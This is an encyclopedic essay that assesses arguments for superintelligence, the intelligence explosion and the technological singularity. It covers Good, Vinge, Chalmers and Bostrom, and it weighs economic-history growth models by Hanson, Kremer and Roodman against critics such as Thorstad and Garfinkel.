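# Superintelligence and the technological singularity: how seriously to take speculative scenarios

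## What superintelligence, the intelligence explosion and the singularity mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in practically all fields of interest. Most writing about it concerns artificial intelligence (AI), though it need not be a machine. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems designing better AI systems, which in turn design better ones. The technological singularity is a point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that predictions about what comes after it fail. Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point at which some quantity becomes infinite, and a few versions of the idea also use that meaning.

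Superintelligence is a level of ability, an intelligence explosion is a process that might lead to it, and the singularity is a break in history or in what people can foresee. Claims about the three are separate, so one can accept any of them and reject the rest. Writers often use all three terms for one event, however. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers reserves the word "singularity" for an intelligence explosion, and many others switch between the two meanings without saying so.

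### A level, a process and a break

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition of a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all areas, among them creative work in science, wisdom and dealing with other people. A chess program therefore doesn't qualify, however well it plays. Chalmers's definition is much more demanding, requiring a superintelligence to be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. A machine that clearly outdid the best specialists in every field would meet Bostrom's definition but might fall far short of Chalmers's.

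Both definitions assume that we can compare intelligence across very different minds. Some philosophers doubt this, and Chalmers concedes that it is open to question. For the sake of argument, he proposes measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

The process needs more care. Recursive self-improvement is the repeated use of AI to make more capable AI, and it can run quickly or slowly. Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines is more capable than the last, from a "speed explosion", in which each generation merely runs faster and so finishes its design work sooner. He then combines them. Suppose that a machine needs two years of its own working time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first round takes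 two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

Infinitely many generations fit inside four years. After *n* generations, speed is 2ⁿ times the original and intelligence is 1.1ⁿ times the original, so both pass every finite level within that time. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Chalmers adds that the laws of physics would stop the growth at a finite level, though perhaps one far beyond human capacity.

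Without the gain in speed, and with everything else unchanged, every round lasts two years, and a tenfold gain in intelligence takes about 24 rounds, or 48 years. Machines are still designing better machines, but too slowly to call it an explosion. If each round doubled intelligence instead of adding 10%, the same tenfold gain would take under seven years. An explosion therefore requires either large gains per round or a short generation time (the time that one round of the loop takes), but not strictly faster machines. Self-improvement alone does not guarantee large gains or short rounds.

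A singularity is a further claim, and an ambiguous one, because the word can mean either a break in history or a failure of prediction. A deep change can be predictable, as the ageing of rich societies was to demographers decades ahead. Nor does unpredictability imply a break in history, since no one can predict next month's share prices and they are not a turning point in human affairs.

Superintelligence could arrive without an intelligence explosion or a singularity, most clearly if progress were slow. Suppose that human engineers improve AI in small steps over eighty years, with no AI systems contributing to the design, until machines outdo the best humans in practically every field. There would have been no explosion, and forecasters in each decade could have seen roughly what the next would bring. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom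 (2009) describes the runaway process as one type of scenario among others and holds that the transition would be pivotal whether it was abrupt or gradual.

An intelligence explosion could also happen without superintelligence, if AI systems improved their successors rapidly for two years and then ran out of gains at about the level of a good human researcher. The term "singularity" has even been used for a change that involves neither. The mathematician John von Neumann, in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958, spoke of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge points out that von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind, rather than superhuman minds.

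In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) deliberately combines these claims to give his argument a definite target. The hypothesis he attacks is that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate, and that this growth will continue until it produces a fundamental discontinuity in human history. He is willing to grant that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he disputes the predicted growth. If he is right, AI could still reach superintelligence slowly. Evidence that AI systems have become very capable also does not by itself show that an intelligence explosion is coming.

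### From Good to the legislators

In 1951, Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", as quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early arguments. Muehlhauser finds a first version of the intelligence explosion idea in the 1959 work of I. J. Good, a statistician who had served on Turing's codebreaking team in the Second World War.

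The famous version came a few years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most later writers date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than humans can, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The argument implies that machine intelligence would increase but not how fast, and later disputes have mostly been about the speed.

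Good was hopeful about the outcome. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Chalmers quotes this passage but stops just before that condition.

Vinge first used "singularity" in its present sense in a 1983 opinion piece and set the idea out fully in the 1993 essay, written for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He compares the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run "what if" experiments in their heads. He argues that minds running these experiments much faster still would leave humans as far behind as humans have left other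 animals. He calls this a singularity because it is a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

AI is only one of Vinge's routes to the singularity. He also lists large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user becomes effectively superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He thinks that amplifying human intelligence may well be easier than building a mind from scratch, since the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. Each route involves superhuman intelligence, which he considers essential to the singularity because without it there would be only a glut of technical riches.

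He also distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. Later writers have kept using this distinction. His example is a dog's mind run at high speed, which might never reach a single human insight even after a thousand years of thought. Speed alone is therefore a doubtful definition of superintelligence.

Vinge reports that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future" and admits that he has only analogies for what lies behind it, yet he discusses human extinction, near-immortality, and selves that can be copied and merged. If every model fails at the singularity, hopeful and fearful forecasts both lose their support, including his own. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that detailed forecasts fail but some general reasoning, such as reasoning about physical limits or competition, still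 holds. Vinge also describes what would happen if he were wrong. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the complexity of the design work, and there would be very powerful machines that never woke up. These predictions and the date range of 2005 to 2030 give the essay more empirical content than its reputation suggests.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. By then the word "singularity" had several meanings, and Chalmers cites a taxonomy by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that groups them into schools. Kurzweil's school stresses accelerating technological change, Vinge's stresses an event horizon beyond which people cannot foresee the future, and Good's stresses the feedback loop of machines designing machines. These are separate claims, so rejecting Kurzweil's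 curves does not by itself refute Good's feedback loop.

Chalmers was the first to discuss the subject at length in academic philosophy. He complained that philosophers and AI researchers had ignored it while people discussed it on internet forums and in popular books, and he restated Good's reasoning as explicit premises so that opponents could see what they had to deny. The paper drew 26 commentaries, to which Chalmers later replied. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) dropped the word "singularity" because he thought it was confused and carried an "aura of techno-utopian connotations", but he kept the intelligence explosion as the part worth studying. Brundage (2015) reviewed the book for the journal *Futures* and judged it markedly more rigorous and comprehensive than anything before it.

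AI researchers were less impressed. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence* (2016), an article by an AI researcher, describes Bostrom's talk at the field's main American conference in February 2016. Some researchers complained online that the invitation gave him undeserved credibility, but most were indifferent and went back to work. On a panel after the talk, Oren Etzioni, who directed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, drew supportive laughter when he called it blissfully devoid of data, though he conceded that the problem made this unavoidable.

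Ten years later, companies and legislators had adopted the vocabulary. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. The bill would prohibit the development and deployment of superintelligent systems and set up a cabinet-level agency to oversee AI. In November, Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's Superintelligence Labs, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people might lose control of machines that improve themselves. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein replied that there was no such risk and that the danger came from the people who control the software. The bill and Wang's post are good evidence of how seriously people now take the idea but poor evidence that it is true, particularly Wang's post, since his employer is trying to build superintelligence.

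### Four senses of "speculative"

Both defenders and opponents call these scenarios speculative. Chalmers does too, and suspects that the "speculative flavor" of the singularity put academics off. But "speculative" covers at least four different complaints, and answering one may not answer the others.

"Speculative" sometimes means unprecedented. A crewed Moon landing was speculative in this way in 1960, yet engineers understood the mechanics and could test the rockets. Whether an event has a precedent also depends on how one describes it. No machine has surpassed humans across the board, but one kind of mind has overtaken others before, and Vinge appeals to that precedent.

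Sometimes the complaint is a lack of direct evidence. Nobody can observe the thing in question or anything closely similar, so everyone has to reason from indirect signs. Researchers can study today's AI systems but not a superintelligent one, and people disagree about whether the two are similar enough for today's systems to count as direct evidence.

A third use is for claims of unknown probability, such as the claim that nuclear powers will go to war. The weapons exist and governments plan for their use, but no method yields a figure that most analysts would accept. An unknown probability is not necessarily a low one. Thorstad says that the singularity hypothesis is an extraordinary claim, meaning one with a low prior probability (the probability it deserves before one looks at the specific evidence for it). That is a substantive judgement, and he argues for it. A critic or believer who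 says only that nobody can know the odds has given no reason to think they are small or large.

Finally, a claim may rest on a chain of unproved steps. If a scenario needs four steps, and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has only about a 41% chance, even though each step is likely. This calculation covers only one route, however. Vinge described several routes to superhuman intelligence, and an outcome with several routes can be more likely than any one of them.

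A claim can be speculative in one of these senses and not in another. An asteroid strike large enough to end civilisation is speculative in none of them, however wild it sounds, because it has geological precedents and astronomers can estimate its frequency. Superintelligence reached slowly has no precedent and no agreed probability, but it needs fewer steps than an intelligence explosion, which also requires self-improvement to be fast and sustained.

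The verdict can also change over time. When Good wrote, nobody had direct evidence about machines improving machines. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) cite AI systems that revise their own prompts, generate their own training data and modify their own source code. They describe large investments in such systems by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others, but also find that most of these loops quickly stop yielding gains. There is now direct evidence about limited self-improvement, some of it unfavourable, but self-improvement that sustains itself is still a conjecture.

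### Four positions

Some people, including Chalmers and Bostrom, regard the scenarios as serious possibilities, and Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* does too. On this view, the stakes are so high, and the change might come so fast, that preparation has to start beforehand even if the odds are modest. Thorstad and other sceptics hold that the premises, especially sustained accelerating growth, are too weak, and that the scenarios deserve little credence without much stronger evidence. Critics of speculative ethics, the ethical debate about technologies that do not exist and may never exist, hold that it draws moral attention and money away from the harms of technologies already in use. Advocates of limited conditional study would ask what follows if particular capabilities arrive, and would stop when knowledge of present technology and institutions no longer constrains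 the answer.

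## Bostrom's argument from the history of economic growth

Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* with economic history. Growth in the world economy has sped up enormously at least twice, once after people took up farming and again with the Industrial Revolution. Each time, the new pace would have seemed absurd to anyone used to the old one, and if growth has sped up this much twice, perhaps it can do so again. The argument takes up about three pages, and Bostrom puts little weight on it, though other writers have relied much more heavily on the same data.

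### Measuring growth

Bostrom measures economic growth by how long the economy takes to add enough productive capacity to keep another million people alive at subsistence level. A few hundred thousand years ago, this took on the order of a million years. By 5000 BC, after the farming revolution, it took two centuries, and today it takes ninety minutes. A year contains about 5,800 such periods, so one year's growth could keep nearly six billion more people at bare subsistence. Population grows far more slowly than that, so most of the added output makes existing people richer.

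This measure is vivid, but it exaggerates the change of pace. Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage, and whatever grows this way has a constant doubling time. A quantity that starts at x₀ and doubles every *d* years reaches

x₀ × 2^(t/d)

after *t* years. Each doubling adds as much as the whole existing stock, so the time needed to add a fixed amount keeps shrinking even if the percentage never changes. Bostrom calculates that at the pace of the past fifty years the world would be 4.8 times richer by 2050 and 34 times richer by 2100. That is growth of about 4% a year, or a doubling every 17 or 18 years. In early farming times the doubling time was roughly 900 years, so the pace has risen about fiftyfold since then. The fall from two centuries to ninety minutes is more than a millionfold, and most of it simply reflects a much larger economy.

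The book's graph of world output requires the same caution. On an ordinary scale, the line stays near zero for thousands of years and then shoots upward, but steady exponential growth also has that shape when plotted over a long enough period. On a logarithmic scale, steady growth is a straight line, which curves upward only if the growth rate rises. The evidence for acceleration is therefore in the doubling times, which Bostrom takes from the economist Robin Hanson.

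### Hanson's growth modes

A growth mode is a long period in which the world economy doubles at a roughly constant rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised several times up to 2000), Hanson fitted a series of these modes to estimates of world output over two million years. In his preferred fit, which has three modes, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. Bostrom reproduces these numbers correctly.

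In this model a new mode starts as a tiny sector inside the old economy. Suppose a sector makes up a millionth of the economy and doubles every ten years while everything else stands still. After twenty doublings, or 200 years, it is as large as all the rest, and soon the whole economy is doubling about every ten years. Most fast-growing sectors slow down when they reach the limits of the wider economy. Hanson proposes that, very rarely, one of them reorganises the economy so thoroughly that the rest starts to grow at its pace. He also suggests that each mode may need an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology before it can begin.

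The simplest version of the model adds the modes together. Hanson prefers to combine the old economy *x* and the new one *y* as

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

where *a* controls how abrupt the change is. With *a* = 1 this is plain addition, a larger value makes the switch sharper, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. He estimates 2.4 for the change to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. For industry, which complemented farming, he gets 0.094. On that estimate the industrial mode overtakes the old one only around 2020, which is why the world economy does not in fact double every 6.3 years. Bostrom mentions this too.

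The prediction follows by division:

224,000 / 909 ≈ 246

909 / 6.3 ≈ 144

A doubling time of 6.3 years is about 2,300 days. If the next mode is 144 times faster, the economy doubles every 16 days, and if it is 246 times faster, every 9 days. Bostrom's "about every two weeks" is towards the slower end. At that rate the economy doubles 26 times a year and grows by a factor of 67 million. In Hanson's illustration, such a mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

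Hanson's paper contains a second fit, a sum of four exponentials. It has the same number of free parameters as the first and matches the data almost as well, but leads to a very different forecast.

| | Three modes, combined | Four exponentials, added |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling times in years | 224,000; 909; 6.3 | 230,000; 860; 58; 15 |
| Average error | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Growth from 1900 to 2000, forecast from data up to 1900 (actual: 37-fold) | 22-fold | 35-fold |
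| Next doubling time | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 0.05 to 4 years |

The second fit did better on the one forecasting test that Hanson ran, and it allows the next doubling time to be anywhere from under three weeks to four years. He prefers the first fit because he finds the 58-year mode hard to interpret and suspects that it only smooths the transition to industry. That is a reasonable reason to prefer a model, but it is weak support for predicting a doubling time measured in weeks.

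Hanson's earlier drafts gave different estimates. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, his short mailing-list announcement of the work in June 1998, put the next doubling time between one month and four years. A March 2000 draft, quoted by Finney (2000) in *Re*, a reply on another list, split prehistory into two modes with doubling times of 1,367,000 and 130,000 years. Growth sped up only about tenfold between those two modes, and another speed-up of that size would give a doubling time of about seven months. The estimate moved this much in two years because Hanson changed his data and his equation.

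### What Bostrom infers

Bostrom argues that if another transition occurred and were about as large as the last two, the economy would double roughly every two weeks. He does not say whether one will occur, or when. Hanson did try to estimate dates, by assuming that the present growth mode will last through about as much growth as earlier ones did. His estimates ranged from 1963 to 2162, depending on the fit and the comparison, and three of them had already passed when he wrote.

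Linking this growth to AI takes a further step. Bostrom remarks that it is hard to imagine an economy doubling in weeks without minds much faster and more efficient than biological ones. He attributes this line of thought to people already persuaded by the growth graphs, then says that the case for a machine intelligence revolution "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises". His own case depends on what he calls optimisation power, the effort applied to improving a system, and recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement.

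The historical argument shows only that a much faster economy shouldn't be dismissed merely because it sounds fantastic, since a hunter or a medieval farmer could have dismissed the present economy on the same grounds. It doesn't show how probable such an economy is, and many things that would have astonished a medieval farmer have never happened. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online study guide to the book, summarizes the chapter as showing that the record makes it more plausible that human-level AI will arrive and bring unprecedented growth. This goes too far, because although an economy that doubled every fortnight would probably have to contain machine minds, no growth record can show that anyone is able to build them.

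### How far the record supports a third jump

Three modes contain only two transitions. If there is a third, and its speed-up comes from the same unknown distribution as the other two, the chance that it falls between them is only one in three, because each of the three values is equally likely to be the middle one. Hanson adds a comparison with the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years before humans appeared. This gives a speed-up of about 150, close to the others, but he concedes that brain size isn't obviously a measure of output.

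The prehistoric data are also very poor. Hanson adapted a series by the economic historian J. Bradford DeLong. DeLong (1998) had estimates of real income from 1820 onward, but for the distant past he had to infer output from population. Before 10,000 BC Hanson has only two population figures, ten thousand people around 2 million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. These imply a doubling every 221,000 years, so the growth rate of the hunting mode rests almost entirely on two guesses. In *WEEK 2*, a page for his graduate course, DeLong (2026) still introduces the longest-run figures as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses". In a version of his paper on the Equitable Growth site, he warns that agreement between estimates does not make them correct. That matters because there are few independent sources, and *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human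 history* (2023), a supplement to the longtermist book *What We Owe the Future*, describes one source's method as "educated guess-work".

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) has a population table to compare with some of Bostrom's figures. It lists 5 million people in 5000 BC, 7 million in 4000 BC and 14 million in 3000 BC. At those rates, adding a million people took about five centuries at first and about 140 years in the next millennium, so Bostrom's "two centuries" is right to within a factor of two or three. Errors of this size do not change the broad pattern, because farming societies clearly grew much faster than foragers, whatever the exact ratio. Even if Hanson's hunting figure were five times too high or too low, the same arithmetic would give a next doubling time of between two days and seven weeks, which is extraordinarily short at either end.

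Growth since Hanson wrote is a better test of his preferred model. With his parameters, the world economy should have doubled about every 13 years between 2000 and 2019, with growth accelerating. Actual output doubled once in those 19 years, according to Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Part of the gap may come from measurement, because DeLong's series includes a fourfold allowance for better products since 1800, but that accounts for less than half of it. The economy has not sped up to the industrial mode's 6.3-year doubling time, the starting point for the two-week figure, as soon as the model predicted.

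Other economists divide the record differently. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, studied total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. He finds that it rises by a roughly constant amount each year, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 every year, it grows by 2% in the first year but by only 1% a year after half a century. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, again find that this pattern fits the data better than exponential growth does, and that professional forecasts follow it too. If they are right, productivity in the industrial era has not grown exponentially, though its yearly gains have still increased suddenly at times.

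Hanson has changed his account of the farming transition. In his paper, he described it as much sharper than the industrial one, but in *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, he expects the two to be about equally smooth, with growth rising gradually from around 100,000 years ago until farming reached nearly full speed about 5,000 years ago. He grants that the data on foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor".

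Income per person in the richest countries has risen by about 2% a year since 1900 without accelerating, and Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, acknowledges that recent data point to a slowdown if anything. This is consistent with Hanson's model, in which growth within a mode is steady until the next mode arrives. But it also makes the model hard to refute, since a century of steady growth is compatible both with a coming jump and with none. DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, thinks the great break already happened, in the long nineteenth century, and that people may never again see so profound a change happen so quickly.

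### One continuous acceleration

Hanson's rivals see no separate modes in the record. They see one process that has been speeding up all along, and Kremer gives the classic explanation. He assumes that output depends on technology *A*, population *p* and a fixed amount of land:

Y = A × pᵅ, with α less than 1.

Because land is fixed, extra people lower income per head. Kremer then assumes, following Malthus, that population grows whenever income is above a fixed level and shrinks whenever it is below. Better technology therefore leads to more people, who are no richer than before. Finally, he assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something. An invention costs the same however many people use it, so a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. With *g* for research productivity per person, these assumptions give

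growth rate of population = g × p / (1 − α).

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate is proportional to the level, so the doubling time halves with every doubling. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) explains this with a toy world that has 100 million people in AD 1 and an initial doubling time of 1,000 years. Its population reaches 200 million around the year 1000, 400 million around 1500, 800 million around 1750 and 1.6 billion around 1875. Kremer's table has 265 million, 425 million, 720 million and 1.3 billion for those years, a close match for such a crude rule. But the toy population becomes infinite around 2001, because its infinitely many doubling times add up to only 2,000 years, just as Chalmers's ever faster machines fit infinitely many generations into four years.

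The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve in 1960 and got an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead been slowing for decades. In Kremer's table, it peaks at about 2% a year in the 1960s. Kremer knew about the slowdown and showed that a more general model, in which rich people have fewer children, can fit both it and the long acceleration before it. He also found that, among societies with no technological contact, those with larger initial populations later had faster growth in both technology and population. This evidence, which does not come from the curve, supports the mechanism but cannot show that it still works in modern economies.

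Roodman applied modern statistics to the same idea. In his model the growth rate of world output is proportional to output raised to a power *B*, subject to random shocks. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential, and if it is 1, the result is Kremer's simple rule. Any value above 0 leads to infinite output at a finite date unless shocks prevent it. Roodman uses data since 10,000 BC, partly because earlier numbers are "especially conjectural", as he explains in a blog post for Open Philanthropy. He estimates *B* at 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by almost half. The median date for this explosion in output is 2047, and the fitted probability that it never happens is about 10⁻⁶⁹.

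Roodman does not ask anyone to believe that probability, and nobody should. It assumes that the equation is exactly right, and he notes that infinite output would break the laws of physics. He reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and might speed up greatly or collapse. In reply to the usual objection, he argues that the steady growth of the past two centuries needs explaining. Standard growth models produce steady growth only when the modeller puts in a steady rate from outside, whereas acceleration follows naturally once people, capital and ideas all reinforce one another.

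Garfinkel (2020), in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, asked whether the growth rate really rose in proportion to output before the twentieth century, and concluded that the evidence does not support this claim. The long debate in the paper's comments is the best place to see where the two sides disagree. Garfinkel doubts that a model with one variable can capture ten thousand years of varied history. If the hyperbolic account is wrong, he thinks growth within each era was most likely irregular, with a rough upper limit. Roodman replies that Garfinkel has refuted only strict proportionality (*B* = 1), and that any *B* above zero still leads to an explosion. But he concedes that his model, when fitted to data up to 1700, gives only about a one in ten chance of output as high as the world reached by 1820, and he accepts that acceleration may well have come in episodes.

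Another defender argues that a model with three separate exponentials has more parameters to get right, so any particular version of it starts out less probable. A critic replies that there are concrete explanations for the sudden shifts, while accounts of smooth acceleration remain vague. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, written by a defender of the acceleration story, calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit. That seems about right for the period before 1900. Continuous acceleration fits the century since less well, because it implies that growth should have kept rising with the size of the economy. Hanson's modes fit that century more easily, but they give less reason to expect another jump.

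### Whether AI could restart the acceleration

Davidson's explanation fits both the long acceleration and the recent steady growth. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. This feedback loop broke around 1880, when families in the leading economies began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Since then the number of researchers has kept growing, but each further advance has needed more research than the last, so growth has stayed roughly steady. If AI systems could replace human labour in both production and research, extra output could pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and restart the loop.

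This argument is better than extrapolating from Hanson's table because it does not need a third jump to resemble the first two. Its prediction is also less extreme. Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. At 30%, the economy doubles every 2.6 years, which is nearly seventy times as long as in Bostrom's illustration. He concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. He thinks stagnation is also highly plausible, since slower population growth will eventually mean fewer new researchers. All the experts in the survey he cites thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average up to 2100. As he points out, though, the survey showed them twentieth-century growth rates and did not mention AI or the longer historical record.

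The strongest objection to Davidson is that some tasks resist automation. If AI does 90% of the work in producing something almost instantly, but the remaining 10% takes people as long as before, output can rise tenfold but no further unless someone automates the rest. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that such limits were weakening. In his model, a singularity depends crucially on how easily information can substitute for conventional inputs, and his tests suggested that one was not near. The tests predate today's AI systems, so they are more useful for deciding what to measure than for judging the current situation.

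Physical limits count against both the explosive forecasts and the assumption that steady growth is the safe default. In *The future of growth*, Vinding quotes Hanson's calculation that if the world economy kept doubling every fifteen years for ten thousand years, it would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰, while our galaxy contains only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. At one doubling every two weeks, the same growth would take about 26 years, so a growth mode that fast would have to be very short. In his original paper, Hanson likewise expected an economy in a much faster mode to reach fundamental limits within a few decades at most.

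## The argument that AI could improve itself rapidly

The argument for rapid self-improvement is about what would happen if a sufficiently intelligent machine took over the work that produced it. It does not rely on records of past growth.

### From one better machine to many

Good stated the argument in a few sentences and left out an intermediate step, which Chalmers spells out. In full it runs:

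1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses any human at designing machines, so it can design a more intelligent machine than any that humans can design.
2. If humans designed the ultraintelligent machine, it is one of the machines that humans can design. So it can design a machine more intelligent than itself.
3. That successor is a better designer again, so the same reasoning applies to it and to every machine after it.
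4. If each machine does what it is capable of, there will be a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

Step 1 needs more support. Good compares the machine with any single person, but thousands of engineers work together to design an advanced computer, using tools that earlier engineers made. A machine slightly better than the best of them could not do the work of them all. People could make up the difference by running many copies of the machine at once, but only if each copy needs little enough computing power. The argument therefore depends on computing resources as well as intelligence.

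Step 4 does not yet amount to an explosion either. Each machine could be more intelligent than the last without intelligence ever passing some limit, just as the numbers 1, 1½, 1¾, 1⅞ and so on keep rising but never reach 2. The argument needs some guarantee about the size of each gain, which Chalmers tries to supply.

### Premises and defeaters

Chalmers writes "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence in his demanding sense. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

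1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
2. Absent defeaters, AI+ will follow soon after AI.
3. Absent defeaters, AI++ will follow soon after AI+.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

Here, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Most believers in the singularity would choose shorter periods, and the longer ones make the conclusion weaker than it sounds. Premise 3 would be true even if machines took thirty years to get from AI+ to AI++, which many people would hesitate to call an explosion.

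A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motives, as when people lose interest in building such machines or governments forbid it. The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in 2026 would be the second kind if it passed and other countries passed similar laws. Chalmers thinks motives are most likely to block an intelligence explosion. But cadets and staff at West Point told him that the American government would not try to prevent one, because a foreign power might then create one first.

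The definition of a defeater does not cover every obstacle. If it did, the argument would show only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. Diminishing returns, for instance, are not a defeater, because a machine that cannot design a much better successor is not being kept from using an ability it has. Anyone who expects severe diminishing returns is therefore denying premise 3.

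Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, meaning a system whose parts follow laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The second argument is stronger evidence that AI is possible than that it will arrive within any particular period, because evolution had an immense amount of time and perhaps a great deal of luck. Chalmers grants that every approach to AI had proved harder than its pioneers expected. In 2010 he said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

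The second premise depends on whether people first build AI with an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible. Neither is brain emulation on its own, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is a better candidate, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. A critic who rejects this premise would have to hold that human intelligence happens to lie roughly at the limit of what is possible, or of what humans can build, and either would be a strange coincidence.

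The intelligence explosion follows from the third premise. Suppose that humans build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If it and every later machine can each build a successor at least 10% more intelligent again, intelligence eventually passes any given level. At 10% a round, a hundredfold rise takes 49 rounds. This reasoning relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. It is the most crucial assumption in his argument, but it only has to hold for some kind of machine that people can build, and for enough rounds to reach superintelligence.

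In his example of what happens if it fails, the first gain is 10%, the next is 5%, and each later gain is half the one before. Each machine still designs a successor more intelligent than itself, as Good's argument requires, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many rounds there are.

Chalmers replies that a 10% gain in ability would probably bring many intellectual breakthroughs, and so make the next gain well over 10%. He says that even among humans, fairly small differences in ability produce large differences in what people design, and gives Turing's computer as an example. But he is comparing people who face the same problems. The proportionality thesis is about later rounds of improvement, when earlier machines have already solved the easier problems, and Turing's superiority to his contemporaries is weak evidence about those rounds. How fast research gets harder is an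 empirical question, and critics have collected a good deal of evidence on it.

The argument can be made without assuming that intelligence is a single measurable thing. Chalmers restates it for any capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability. If people can build systems that program better than they do, and if better programmers can build proportionately better programmers, then programming ability explodes. The wider consequences depend on which other abilities improve along with programming. Chalmers finds it more plausible that the capacity to do science would improve than that the capacity to be happy would. This version is easier to test than the original, and it makes clearer that AI systems might become superb at writing software while staying mediocre at much else.

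### Optimisation power against recalcitrance

None of this settles how fast the explosion would go. Bostrom takes up that problem in *Superintelligence*, under the name of take-off, the passage from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. A slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He concludes that a fast or moderate take-off is likely, though he does not exclude a slow one. His model is a single relation:

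rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

If effort doubles while recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence rises twice as fast. *Superintelligence 6*, the online study guide's section on this chapter, treats this relation as true by definition. That seems right, because any slowdown that lower effort cannot explain counts as higher recalcitrance. The predictions come from how Bostrom expects effort and recalcitrance to change.

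He expects optimisation power to rise in two stages. First, a machine of about human level would attract investors and researchers, who would add to the effort to improve it. Later, the system would reach what he calls the crossover, after which it would contribute more to its own improvement than people do. From then on, each gain in intelligence would add to the effort behind the next one.

Ordinary tools are far from crossover. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's staff spent 0.5% of their working time on searches, the time saved would bring the company's next improvement only about 0.05% sooner. Improving an AI system that did most of the research and programming at its developer would speed up the next improvement much more.

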